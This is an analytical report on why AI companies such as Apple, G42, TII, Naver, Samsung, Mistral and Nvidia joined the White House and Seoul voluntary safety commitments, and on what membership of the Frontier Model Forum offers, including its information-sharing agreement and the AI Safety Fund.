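Apple is the clearest case of a company joining after a new product brought it into the field. In July 2023 it had no generative AI product on the market. *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI from OpenAI* (2023), published soon after the first round by EDRM, a legal-technology publication, considered whether the White House had left Apple out or Apple had declined to attend, but reached no conclusion. It cited a report in The Verge that Apple was testing a chatbot but had no idea what to do with it.

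In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices. *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety* (Crouse, 2024) describes a product that would combine OpenAI's ChatGPT with Apple's own AI to improve Siri, its voice assistant. Apple signed the commitments in July, shortly before developers were due to get a test version and ahead of the public release in October. The timing made sense because several of the commitments concern what a company does before or at a release.

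Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, linked Apple's signing to its June announcements, calling it "a natural outgrowth of that" in Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024). He had an interest in this explanation. In the same interview he cited Apple's signature as evidence that the commitments had become the "cornerstone" of responsible AI innovation, and that claim is more convincing if every serious developer eventually signs.

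Apple does not appear to have given a reason. Neither the White House announcement nor the coverage by Tech Brew, Crouse, Reuters and FedScoop (*Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*) contains a statement from the company. The sequence of events is well established, but the motive is an inference. Having a product does not oblige a company to sign, and Midjourney never joined the list although it sold an image generator throughout this period.

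The announcement also came 270 days after Biden's executive order and a year and five days after the first round of White House pledges. Apple's signature took up one sentence in a progress report on what federal agencies had done under the order. The timing suited the administration, which could show that its policy was still attracting large companies. It seems less likely that Apple was seeking publicity, since it appears to have said nothing. It may still have welcomed the coverage, which took no effort on its part and presented it as joining Google, Microsoft and Meta.

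Heading off stricter rules was another possible motive, but probably a weaker one for Apple than for the September signers. By July 2024, according to Tech Brew, efforts in Congress had slowed before the election, and Republicans had promised to repeal the executive order if Trump won. Buchanan doubted that much legislation would pass that year. Apple therefore had less reason to worry about a new law than Nvidia did when its chief scientist was testifying about one.

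It is unclear how much Apple promised, because the White House did not say whether Apple had signed the July or the September text. The testing and reporting promises in the July text would have applied to Apple's own models only if they beat the best in the industry. The September text would also have covered a model that was better than Apple's previous best. OpenAI, which had signed in the first round, was responsible for ChatGPT.

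### Four names before the Paris summit

Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia were added to the Seoul list with much less ceremony. MLex found the additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began, in an updated document on the British government's website. The technology ministry did not respond to MLex's questions.

The date in the UK government's update log shows when officials changed the list, not when any company signed. The entry for that day refers to additional organisations "who have agreed" to the commitments. Each of the four could have agreed at any time in the previous eight and a half months, and not necessarily together. One could have joined a few weeks after Seoul and another a few days before Paris.

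Even so, the summit probably explains the update. The first signers had promised to publish their safety frameworks by then, so reporters and other governments were likely to look at the list, which gave the British government a reason to update it. Publicity is a weaker explanation for why the companies signed. In May 2024 the government announced the first 16 signers as a "historic first", with supporting quotations, but it added the four newcomers by revising a web page. Companies that wanted attention could have announced their signatures themselves, but MLex, which learned of them from the revised page, did not cite any such announcement.

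None of the four had taken part in the Seoul summit, where companies would have found out about the pledge more easily. For some of them, the delay may simply be the time it took officials and companies to get in touch. British officials already knew Nvidia, though, because it had attended the earlier summit at Bletchley Park.

The companies were in very different positions when they were listed as signatories. Magic, a Californian start-up, was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by automating research and programming. It had already published a safety framework, so it had largely done what the Seoul commitments required, and its listing mainly gave that work official recognition.

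Nvidia published its framework only after it joined the list. That was later than the first signers had agreed to publish theirs, though it is unclear whether the Paris deadline applied to companies that joined so close to it. No change in Nvidia's business obviously explains the timing. Its best-known event of the previous weeks was a fall in its share price after DeepSeek, which had reportedly managed without Nvidia's most powerful chips, released a popular model. Nvidia had joined similar efforts before. NVIDIA's *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* cited the company's 2023 endorsement of the White House commitments when it joined a group that an American standards agency had set up to develop tools and methods for AI safety. Joining a third voluntary arrangement fits that record, and no new product is needed to explain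 it.

There is even less evidence about why MiniMax and 01.AI joined late. They were listed about two months after the Chinese industry launched its own safety commitments, which fits the pattern Singer described. But most signers of the domestic pledge never joined the Seoul list, so the pledge's launch cannot fully explain why these two companies did.

### Did lax enforcement make signing cheaper?

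Companies that signed in September 2023 had little time to see whether the July signers would be punished, since fewer than eight weeks had passed. They also didn't need to wait to learn whether the pledge carried penalties, because the July text already showed that it didn't. The September signers accepted a wider scope than the companies before them, so in that respect joining later meant committing to more.

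This explanation is more plausible for Apple, which had a year to see that the government was not checking on signers. When Apple joined, Tech Brew reported that experts were sceptical of the pledge because it could not be enforced. But Apple could have drawn the same conclusion in January 2024, and the launch of Apple Intelligence explains the month it joined much better. Wang and colleagues later gave Apple the lowest score of the 16 signers. Apple may have scored badly because it expected no consequences, or because it had signed only five months before their cut-off date and published little.

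By February 2025 Nvidia had been signed up to the White House commitments for 17 months with no known penalty, so of the four Seoul newcomers it had the best first-hand knowledge of how few consequences signing could have. But the Seoul pledge's deadline for safety frameworks had not yet passed, and nobody knew how governments or journalists would treat companies that missed it. Wang and colleagues did not publish their systematic check of the White House commitments until August 2025, six months after the last late signer appeared on either list.

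The timing of the signatures is also evidence against this explanation. If weak enforcement attracted companies, more should have joined as evidence of it accumulated. Instead, eight companies joined the White House list within two months of the first round, one joined in the following year, and none has joined since. The benefits of signing may have fallen over the same period, particularly after January 2025, when the administration that had celebrated each new signature left office. That would hide any effect of weak enforcement, but there would still be no positive evidence of one.

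Signing was easier for some late signers because they already did part of what the pledge required. Adobe was labelling images before it promised to, Scale AI was selling the tests that the pledge called for, and Magic had written its framework. These companies knew signing would be easy without first seeing others go unpunished. Nvidia, by contrast, did not yet have a framework when it signed the Seoul pledge.

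## Why did Gulf, Korean and European companies sign the Seoul commitments?

The first 16 companies to sign the Seoul commitments included G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) from Abu Dhabi, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Mistral AI from France. None of the five had signed the White House commitments, and they had less reason than Nvidia or Palantir to worry about bills in Congress.

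The five Gulf, Korean and European companies explained their decisions only briefly, if at all. The UK government's announcement included statements from all 16 signers except Naver, Samsung and Mistral. The leaders of the two Korean companies spoke at the summit instead, but Mistral does not appear to have given a reason anywhere. Most accounts of what the five hoped to gain are therefore inferences from their businesses, their governments and the timing.

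| Company | Owners in 2024 | Best-known models in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Abu Dhabi group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, with Microsoft as a minority investor | Jais (Arabic), Med42 (medicine) |
| TII | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon |
| Naver | Public shareholders | HyperCLOVA X (Korean and English) |
| Samsung Electronics | Public shareholders, under the founding Lee family's leadership | Gauss |
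| Mistral AI | Its founders and venture capital funds, with a small investment from Microsoft | Mixtral, Mistral Large |

All five companies trailed the leading American developers. Mistral came closest, and by its own account Mistral Large was second only to GPT-4 among models available to businesses through an API. The promise to stop covers only frontier AI, so it probably did not affect anything the other four were selling, and their main immediate obligation was the safety framework due by February 2025.

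### G42 and American chips

G42 runs data centres in the Middle East and elsewhere. It needed advanced American chips, and export rules allowed the US government to restrict their sale to the company.

In 2023 American officials thought that G42 was too close to the Chinese government. The company promised to cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that December, "We cannot work with both sides", according to Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was not satisfied. In January 2024 his committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American exporters generally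 need a licence to supply. G42 denied the allegations and said its strategy was to align fully with its American partners, according to The Malaysian Insight's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). By 10 February it had sold its stake in Chinese companies, and Gallagher welcomed the sale, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

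Microsoft's investment followed in April, five weeks before the Seoul announcement. Microsoft (2024) said that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies also made a binding agreement on security and responsible AI, developed in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* interpreted the board seat as an assurance to Washington that G42 was respecting American limits on its relations with China.

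G42's decision to sign in Seoul could have been another step in the same campaign. The company had not attended the Bletchley summit, and it joined an international safety pledge only after partnering with Microsoft, which signed the same text. Emirati officials were already lobbying the Biden administration for chips by then, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Smith may have encouraged G42 to sign, though nobody seems to have reported that he did.

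G42's group chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, gave a different reason in the British announcement, saying that safety frameworks and transparent governance would protect the company's own technology and help AI to benefit humanity. He did not mention chips or the United States.

Signing was also a poor way to get American chips. Washington feared that Chinese organisations would obtain American technology through G42, but the Seoul commitments mostly concern what a company's models can do. Signers agree to protect unreleased model weights, but the commitments contain no rules on where chips go or who may use a data centre. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed on the same day, so signing could hardly show that a company had distanced itself from China.

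American decisions since then also suggest that G42's signature carried little weight. Seven weeks after the summit, two House chairmen asked for a classified briefing because they still feared that technology from Microsoft's deal with G42 could reach the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Letter to NSA on Microsoft's Billion Dollar Partnership with UAE Firm G42*, 2024). The first large approval came on 19 November 2025, when the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on security and reporting requirements and did not mention the Seoul commitments. The department gave the same allowance to Humain, a Saudi company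 that never signed them.

G42 tried to reassure Washington about chips by making promises specifically about them. In February 2026 it announced a voluntary framework for protecting American processors in its data centres. An American official told a House committee that the framework would involve cryptographic tracking and checks on end users, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026).

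In July 2026 the Commerce Department went further and let two Emirati AI companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies them as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires them to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. The official explanation for the decision cites military and commercial ties and the UAE's own export controls, while the Hindustan Times article links it to Emirati support for the United States in its war with Iran.

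Access to chips was clearly G42's priority in 2024, but there is little evidence that signing the Seoul commitments helped to secure it. The signature may have been more useful as a general sign of respectability to Western partners. OpenAI, which also signed, later became one of G42's largest Western partners, with G42 building a one-gigawatt data centre for it in the UAE.

### What G42 published

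G42 did more than the other four to carry out the pledge. It published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit, and tied it to the Seoul commitments (G42, 2025). SaferAI and METR, a non-profit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, helped to develop the framework.

G42's framework sets thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model would cross the biological threshold if, for example, it enabled someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon. As a model becomes more dangerous, G42 is supposed to strengthen its protections, which have four levels of safeguards against misuse and four levels of security against theft. G42 may release a model openly at the lowest security level. The press release also mentions risks from autonomous decision-making, but G42's online summary lists autonomous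 operation only as a possible future addition.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. G42's framework contains all nine, as do those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. However, METR had advised G42, and its comparison records only whether an element is present, not whether it is strict or whether the company follows it.

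G42's governance arrangements are less impressive. The press release refers to "independent governance mechanisms", but all four people it names to the framework's governance board hold posts at G42. The outside check is an annual external review, which G42 has promised along with a public transparency report. The first year after the framework's publication ended in February 2026. Those reviews and reports would tell outsiders more about G42's conduct than the framework can.

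### TII and a place among the leaders

TII had a stronger record as a model developer than G42, but it was not at the frontier. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, one of the largest language models anyone could download at the time. Falcon 2, released eight days before the Seoul announcement, was much smaller, and TII compared it with the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.

Recognition was therefore an obvious attraction. The British announcement counted TII among the world's most significant AI companies and listed it before Google and OpenAI. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, said she was delighted to join "the other global AI players" in Seoul. She also cited safety, saying that society could get the full benefit of generative AI only if trustworthiness remained central to its development.

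Her remark comes close to naming recognition as a motive, but executives usually say such things on these occasions. TII's position is stronger evidence, because a state-funded institute does not need to win over investors and Abu Dhabi has spent heavily to become known as a centre of AI. The UAE had two signatories on the first Seoul list, as many as South Korea and more than any other country except the United States.

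The Emirati government also took part in the summit's diplomacy. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* lists the UAE among the 27 countries that, with the European Union, agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The UAE did not join the smaller group that signed the Seoul Declaration and planned a network of AI safety institutes. The signatures of TII and G42 gave the UAE a larger presence than its diplomatic role alone would have, though nobody appears to have shown that the government told either company to sign.

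In TII's statement, Aaraj also said that the institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models, which makes the Seoul commitments harder to keep. Once TII publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users can remove many of the safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter after discovering a danger, but TII would have to find the danger before release and withhold the weights. A safety framework would be the natural place to explain which model abilities would make it do so.

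TII does not appear to have published a safety framework, based on METR's records. The December 2025 review, ten months after the deadline, included 12 frameworks but none from TII, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists TII among the signers that have yet to publish.

G42 and TII are both from Abu Dhabi and signed the Seoul commitments on the same day, but only G42 published a safety framework. This may be because G42 depended on American partners who were scrutinising its conduct, while TII mostly gave its models away. Two cases are too few to be sure, and a framework may simply have seemed less urgent to TII, a research institute whose models were well behind the best.

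### Naver, Samsung and the host government

South Korea's government was one of the two that announced the commitments, so Korean companies would have found it awkward not to sign. President Yoon Suk Yeol co-chaired the leaders' session on 21 May, and Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, and Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, took part. Eleven private organisations joined that session, according to Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024). Signing came with a chance for the two Korean companies to speak in front of world leaders alongside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

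Neither man presented safety mainly as preventing catastrophes. Samsung's chairman promised to help develop international standards, put AI into the company's products and narrow technological gaps between countries. He said minimising misuse and maximising benefits had to be "a global conversation". Samsung made its money from phones, chips and other electronics, so it probably cared more about its general reputation than about recognition as a developer of language models.

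Lee Hae-jin warned that if only a few AI models dominated, they would shape how future generations understood history and culture. He said Naver would help other countries obtain "sovereign AI", meaning models that they control and that reflect their languages and values. His warning sounded sincere, but it was also a sales pitch, because Naver could offer governments an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. A place on the Seoul list might make Naver look like a more credible supplier, though this is an inference, since Lee did not link the signature to any commercial benefit.

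The evidence that the Korean government influenced Samsung and Naver is circumstantial. The government organised the summit, gave both companies a prominent part in it and welcomed their signatures. But no account has emerged of officials pressing them to sign, and two other Korean companies at the summit, LG AI Research and SK Telecom, did not sign. If officials did apply pressure, either it was too weak to bring in every Korean participant or they applied it only to the two best-known companies.

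### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

The government also had an easier pledge for Korean companies. On 22 May, the day after the safety commitments, 14 companies adopted the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a forum in Seoul. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo gave the opening speech, and Science Minister Lee Jong-ho described the pledge as a commitment to "responsible AI development and benefit-sharing", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024).

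The signers included Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom, the four large Korean companies missing from the safety list. The names in The Korea Times match those in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), which also lists Cisco as joining on 13 August. The table compares the two lists as they stood at the end of the summit.

| | Signed the Business Pledge | Did not sign the Business Pledge |
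|---|---|---|
| **Signed the safety commitments** | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung | Amazon, G42, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, TII, xAI, Zhipu |
| **Did not sign the safety commitments** | Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce, SK Telecom | – |

The Business Pledge covers safety, innovation and inclusion. In its safety section, as in the other text, companies promise to manage risks internally, respond to safety incidents and work on ways of identifying AI-generated content. However, the pledge has no risk thresholds, no deadline for publishing a framework and no promise to stop developing a dangerous model. Several of its safety promises apply only "where appropriate".

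Much of the rest reads like industrial policy. Signers promise to keep investing in state-of-the-art models, work with start-ups, offer internships and launch services for vulnerable people. A telephone company such as KT could make these promises without building a frontier model. Adobe and Salesforce, which make business software, also signed.

LG AI Research and SK Telecom signed the Business Pledge but not the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories of the Business Pledge recognised the commitments by name and promised responsible development in line with them, so both companies knew about the stricter pledge by 22 May at the latest. They endorsed it in general terms without accepting its obligations. They may have declined to sign it, or officials may equally have intended the Business Pledge for them from the start. The second explanation is more plausible for SK Telecom than for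 LG AI Research, which was developing its own large language models under the name EXAONE.

Naver, one of the two Korean companies on the safety list, was already preparing a safety framework when it signed. It planned to unveil the framework in June 2024, eight months before the deadline. The commitments may have affected the framework's wording or timing, but they are unlikely to be why Naver started work on it.

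Naver's framework covers loss of human control over AI and misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons. METR found five of its nine elements in the framework, including regular evaluations and conditions for halting deployment. The four it did not find were capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting development and a commitment to test for a model's full capabilities. Naver published on time, but the first three missing elements correspond closely to Seoul commitments, so on METR's reading the framework covers only part of what the company had promised.

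Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other product instead of in a data centre. METR mentions it separately and does not count it among the 12 frameworks for frontier AI. Models that fit on a phone are far smaller than the leading ones, so Samsung's framework covers the AI that its customers use but not the severe risks for which governments wrote the commitments. This was a sensible thing to write if Samsung had no frontier model, but it was not the framework that signers had promised.

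South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Korean companies that train models at that scale will have these legal duties whether or not they signed in Seoul.

### Mistral and the regulation of models

Mistral's signature is the hardest of the five to explain, because the company had recently argued against rules for AI models. During the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act in late 2023, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the law should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models alone. The French, German and Italian governments similarly proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models instead of detailed legal requirements.

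A voluntary pledge fits Mistral's preference for self-regulation. But the Seoul commitments apply to general-purpose models themselves, whatever product they are used in. Mistral therefore voluntarily accepted the kind of obligation it had not wanted in law, with stricter terms on halting development. Either it mainly objected to legal compulsion or it did not expect the pledge to affect its work much.

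Mistral signed too late to influence the text of the EU AI Act, which EU governments approved in its final form on 21 May 2024, the same day as the Seoul announcement. The Act included duties for developers of general-purpose models, but officials had yet to write the detailed code explaining how to meet them, so a record of voluntary cooperation could still have been useful to Mistral. It was also the only company based in Europe on the list, and France was to host the next summit. Mistral's absence would have embarrassed the French government, which had supported the company in Brussels. These motives are plausible, but Mistral has not confirmed any of them.

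Mistral had not published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, still recommended that Mistral publish a full one. The institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine developers. Mistral came last, with 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The institute wrote that Mistral's leadership consistently played down frontier risks and sometimes dismissed them.

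The grade depends partly on the panel's views about existential risk, which Mistral does not share, and Mistral was not among the five companies that returned the institute's questionnaire. The missing framework is easier to judge, because Mistral had promised to publish one.

The EU may have obtained more from Mistral than the Seoul summit did. In July 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act, but Mistral agreed to sign the EU Code the same month. The Code requires developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk to write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers and give it to the European Commission's AI Office, though they do not have to publish all of it. If Mistral has such a model, regulators may already hold the kind of framework that the company promised the public in Seoul.

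## What does the Frontier Model Forum offer its members?

The Forum mainly benefits its six members by giving them a confidential channel for sharing information about weaknesses in AI models and threats to them. Most of its other work, including technical reports and research grants, also helps outsiders. Each member probably pays about $500,000 a year in dues. There appears to be no public evidence that xAI, Nvidia, Apple, Mistral or Cohere ever applied to join.

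Companies joined the two government pledges by making public promises, whereas the Forum is a membership organisation whose applicants must meet published criteria and can be turned away. Members receive what economists would call a club benefit, an advantage that can be denied to outsiders. This gives companies a stronger reason to pay than public reports do, because a company can read a public report whether or not it helped to pay for it.

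### From four members to six

In a joint statement published by Google in July 2023, the Forum's four founders welcomed any organisation that met three criteria, but the Forum could not yet process applications. It hired its executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023 and its first other employee in March 2024, according to its tax filing for the year to June 2024 on Siviq, a website that republishes the accounts of American non-profits. During that year the Forum also wrote new membership criteria and set up an application process.

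Futurism pointed out that Meta and Elon Musk were missing from the founding group, and PhoneArena's *Apple stays still as Google, Microsoft commit to control AI* noted Apple's absence. Meta joined with Amazon the following May, the day before the Seoul announcement. The Frontier Model Forum did not connect the two events, but all six members signed in Seoul, so they may have wanted to arrive there as a united group.

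The simplest explanation for the ten-month wait is that the Forum had no application process. Its narrow founding definition of a frontier model may also have been an obstacle. It is unknown whether either company had asked to join earlier.

The membership criteria have changed since 2023. The table compares the founding criteria, what the Forum required of Amazon and Meta, and the criteria in the Forum's *Membership*.

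| | July 2023 | Amazon and Meta, May 2024 | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | Develops and deploys frontier models | Is "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models | Has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale |
| **Safety** | Shows a strong commitment, both technical and institutional | Has a record of building safeguards into development | Publicly acknowledges the risks, publishes guidelines for managing them, reviews models throughout their life and supports outside research |
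| **Contribution** | Takes part in joint projects and supports the Forum | Commits to contributing | Takes part in workshops and pays for at least three years |

The first criterion became looser. A company without a frontier model of its own can now qualify if it has the means to build one or runs such models on a large scale. The safety criterion became more specific and now requires a review process that can delay or suspend a release. This resembles the Seoul promise to stop, but the Forum sets no threshold at which a member must delay or suspend a release.

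The Forum assesses the evidence in private. It does not appear to have published any member's application, the name of any company it rejected, or a procedure for removing a member that no longer qualifies. Wang and colleagues found that Forum members scored higher than other companies on the White House commitments. But the Forum admits companies partly for their safety record, so the scores cannot show that membership improved their conduct.

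Existing members have a lot of influence over the Forum. According to the tax filing, each voting member appoints one director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company, most of whom work on policy or public affairs. A company that applies is therefore asking to join a body that its competitors oversee. The founders had also promised an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds, but the Forum's later description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of member representatives.

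*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, lists the same six members.

### The confidential channel

AI companies often have reasons to warn one another about a danger. For example, a researcher at one company might find a prompt that makes its model ignore its safeguards and explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and the same prompt might work on a rival's model. Publishing the prompt would alert criminals as well as the rival, while a private message could reveal trade secrets or lead competition authorities to ask what else the two companies were discussing.

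The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on an agreement to deal with these problems. All six companies signed it. The Forum announced it on 28 March 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information.

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's restrictions) or corrupted training data.
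- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including details of who is responsible and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in cyberattacks, weapons development or acting without human direction.

*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a 2025 agreement limited to members of the Frontier Model Forum. Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its products. Outsiders could read those publications too, so members gained little beyond a more direct warning. The 2025 agreement covers information that may never become public.

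The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gave no figures for how much the companies had shared and no example of a danger prevented, and no independent body appears to have checked its account.

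Two months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google object when Chinese competitors do this with their models on a large scale, in breach of their terms of service.

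Meserole describes adversarial distillation as a security threat because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. The companies also have a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying their products, so the case is good evidence that the channel is useful to members but weaker evidence that it makes the public safer.

The channel also gives members a reason to be selective about who joins. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the six finds 10 serious flaws a year that nobody else has found and shares them all, so that each gives 10 and receives 50. A seventh company would receive 60 whether it found 10 flaws or only one, but each of the others would gain only the flaws it found, and they would have to trust another company with their secrets. Requiring members to contribute makes sense under these conditions, though a smaller developer might struggle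 to meet the requirement even if it took safety seriously.

Non-members may eventually get part of this benefit. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to test voluntary sharing with them, starting with other frontier AI companies. When Meserole described the agreement in June, he mentioned only members as parties, and there seems to be no public report that the trial has begun.

Governments are also outside the Forum, although its founders intended it to share information with them. A Frontier Model Forum (2026) brief on incident reporting describes how a developer might voluntarily tell an agency about a new capability or the early results of its own tests. Such exchanges do not require the Forum, since many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Meserole.

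### Reports that anyone can use

The Forum publishes guidance on how to test models, set risk thresholds and choose safeguards. This includes a series of technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice, including one on third-party assessments. Members help write the guidance through working groups, and anyone can read it.

xAI has used them without being a member. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), its safety framework from December of that year, the company refers to the Forum's best practices, such as its protocols for red-teaming, alongside standards from public and international bodies. A non-member can therefore get the benefit of the guidance for nothing.

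Members get the chance to influence what counts as good practice. In March 2025, for example, the Forum published a brief on what companies should disclose about tests for biological dangers. It divides the information into three tiers: what to tell the public, what to share only with trusted experts and what to keep private. The annual report says this reflects preliminary thinking among the member companies. If other developers or regulators adopt the tiers, they will be using a disclosure standard that the companies under scrutiny helped write.

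The guidance could also influence formal standards. Meserole told Congress that the Forum contributes to standards work, citing an American project to standardise frameworks for managing frontier AI risks. A company that helped write the guidance is less likely to face a later standard that requires something it does not already do. Non-members can also take part in standards work, but they miss the earlier discussions in the Forum's working groups.

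### The AI Safety Fund

The fund, which the founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023, mainly benefits people outside the member companies. The annual report describes it as a $12 million initiative supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, an investor and philanthropist. The report does not break down their contributions. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, are not listed as supporters.

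The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, made it available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with bacterial weapons. At the time of the annual report, it was waiting to publish until reviewers had considered whether the material itself was dangerous.

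The fund gives members better tests for their models, but any other developer that can get hold of the tests benefits too. The founders also gain credit for paying into it. The fund does little to explain why a company would join the Forum, since an outsider can use much of the research without contributing and could make its own grants if it wanted the credit.

### A joint voice without lobbying

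The Forum lets its members speak to officials collectively. In March 2025 it responded to the US government's request for information on the AI Action Plan. Meserole's appearance before Congress gave members another opportunity to do so. Officials may find a non-profit dedicated to safety more persuasive than a company defending its own product.

The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, but he made two suggestions that would suit the Forum's members. He said policymakers should strengthen existing information-sharing channels rather than create entirely new ones, and he asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the first would also preserve the importance of a channel that the Forum controls.

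Companies do not need the Forum to reach politicians. xAI and Nvidia are not members, but they had as much access to President Trump as members did when he announced a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" in September 2026. Their chief executives signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, so membership evidently did not produce a common position.

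### What membership costs

The Forum does not publish its dues, but its accounts suggest that each member pays about $500,000 a year. It reported revenue of $2 million for its first financial year, when it had four members for most of the year, and $3 million for its second, when it had six throughout. Equal shares would be $500,000 in both years. The tax filing also shows that the Forum was owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024. The companies may pay different amounts, but if the estimate is right, the minimum three-year commitment costs $1.5 million. That would be trivial for Apple or Nvidia and small for any company that can afford to train frontier models.

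The staff time that membership takes is harder to estimate. According to the filing, directors work an average of one hour a week for the Forum, unpaid by the Forum. Safety researchers probably spend more time than that on workshops, working groups and drafts, and their time is likely to matter more to a small developer than to Google.

Legal work is another cost. The Forum spent $202,278 on lawyers in its first year, about a fifth of its total expenses of just over $1 million. Some of that must have gone on setting up the organisation, but the filing does not separate this from work on competition law. Members' own lawyers also spent time on the information-sharing agreement. The legal risk remains. Meserole was still asking for guidance 14 months after the companies signed, and he said that clarity about adversarial distillation would be especially valuable. This suggests that companies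 are unsure how far they can cooperate against it.

Joining also invites scrutiny. Futurism called the new body "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules. Members must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to society and public safety, and critics can quote that statement when a member releases a model too quickly. A company that tells regulators such risks are exaggerated may object to this requirement more than to the dues.

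### Five companies outside the Forum

Anyone can write to the Forum about membership, so the lack of an invitation explains a company's absence less well here than it does for the government pledges. Absent companies may never have applied, or the Forum may have rejected them without either side saying so. The evidence for xAI, Nvidia, Apple, Mistral and Cohere covers only whether they would have met the membership criteria and what else they chose to join.

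**Mistral** is the clearest case of a company that probably did not qualify. It had no safety framework, and in the Future of Life Institute's view, its leaders habitually play down frontier risks. Both count against it under the Forum's safety criterion. Mistral could have written a framework and changed its public position. It did neither, which may mean it had little interest in joining, but it does not seem to have commented on the Forum.

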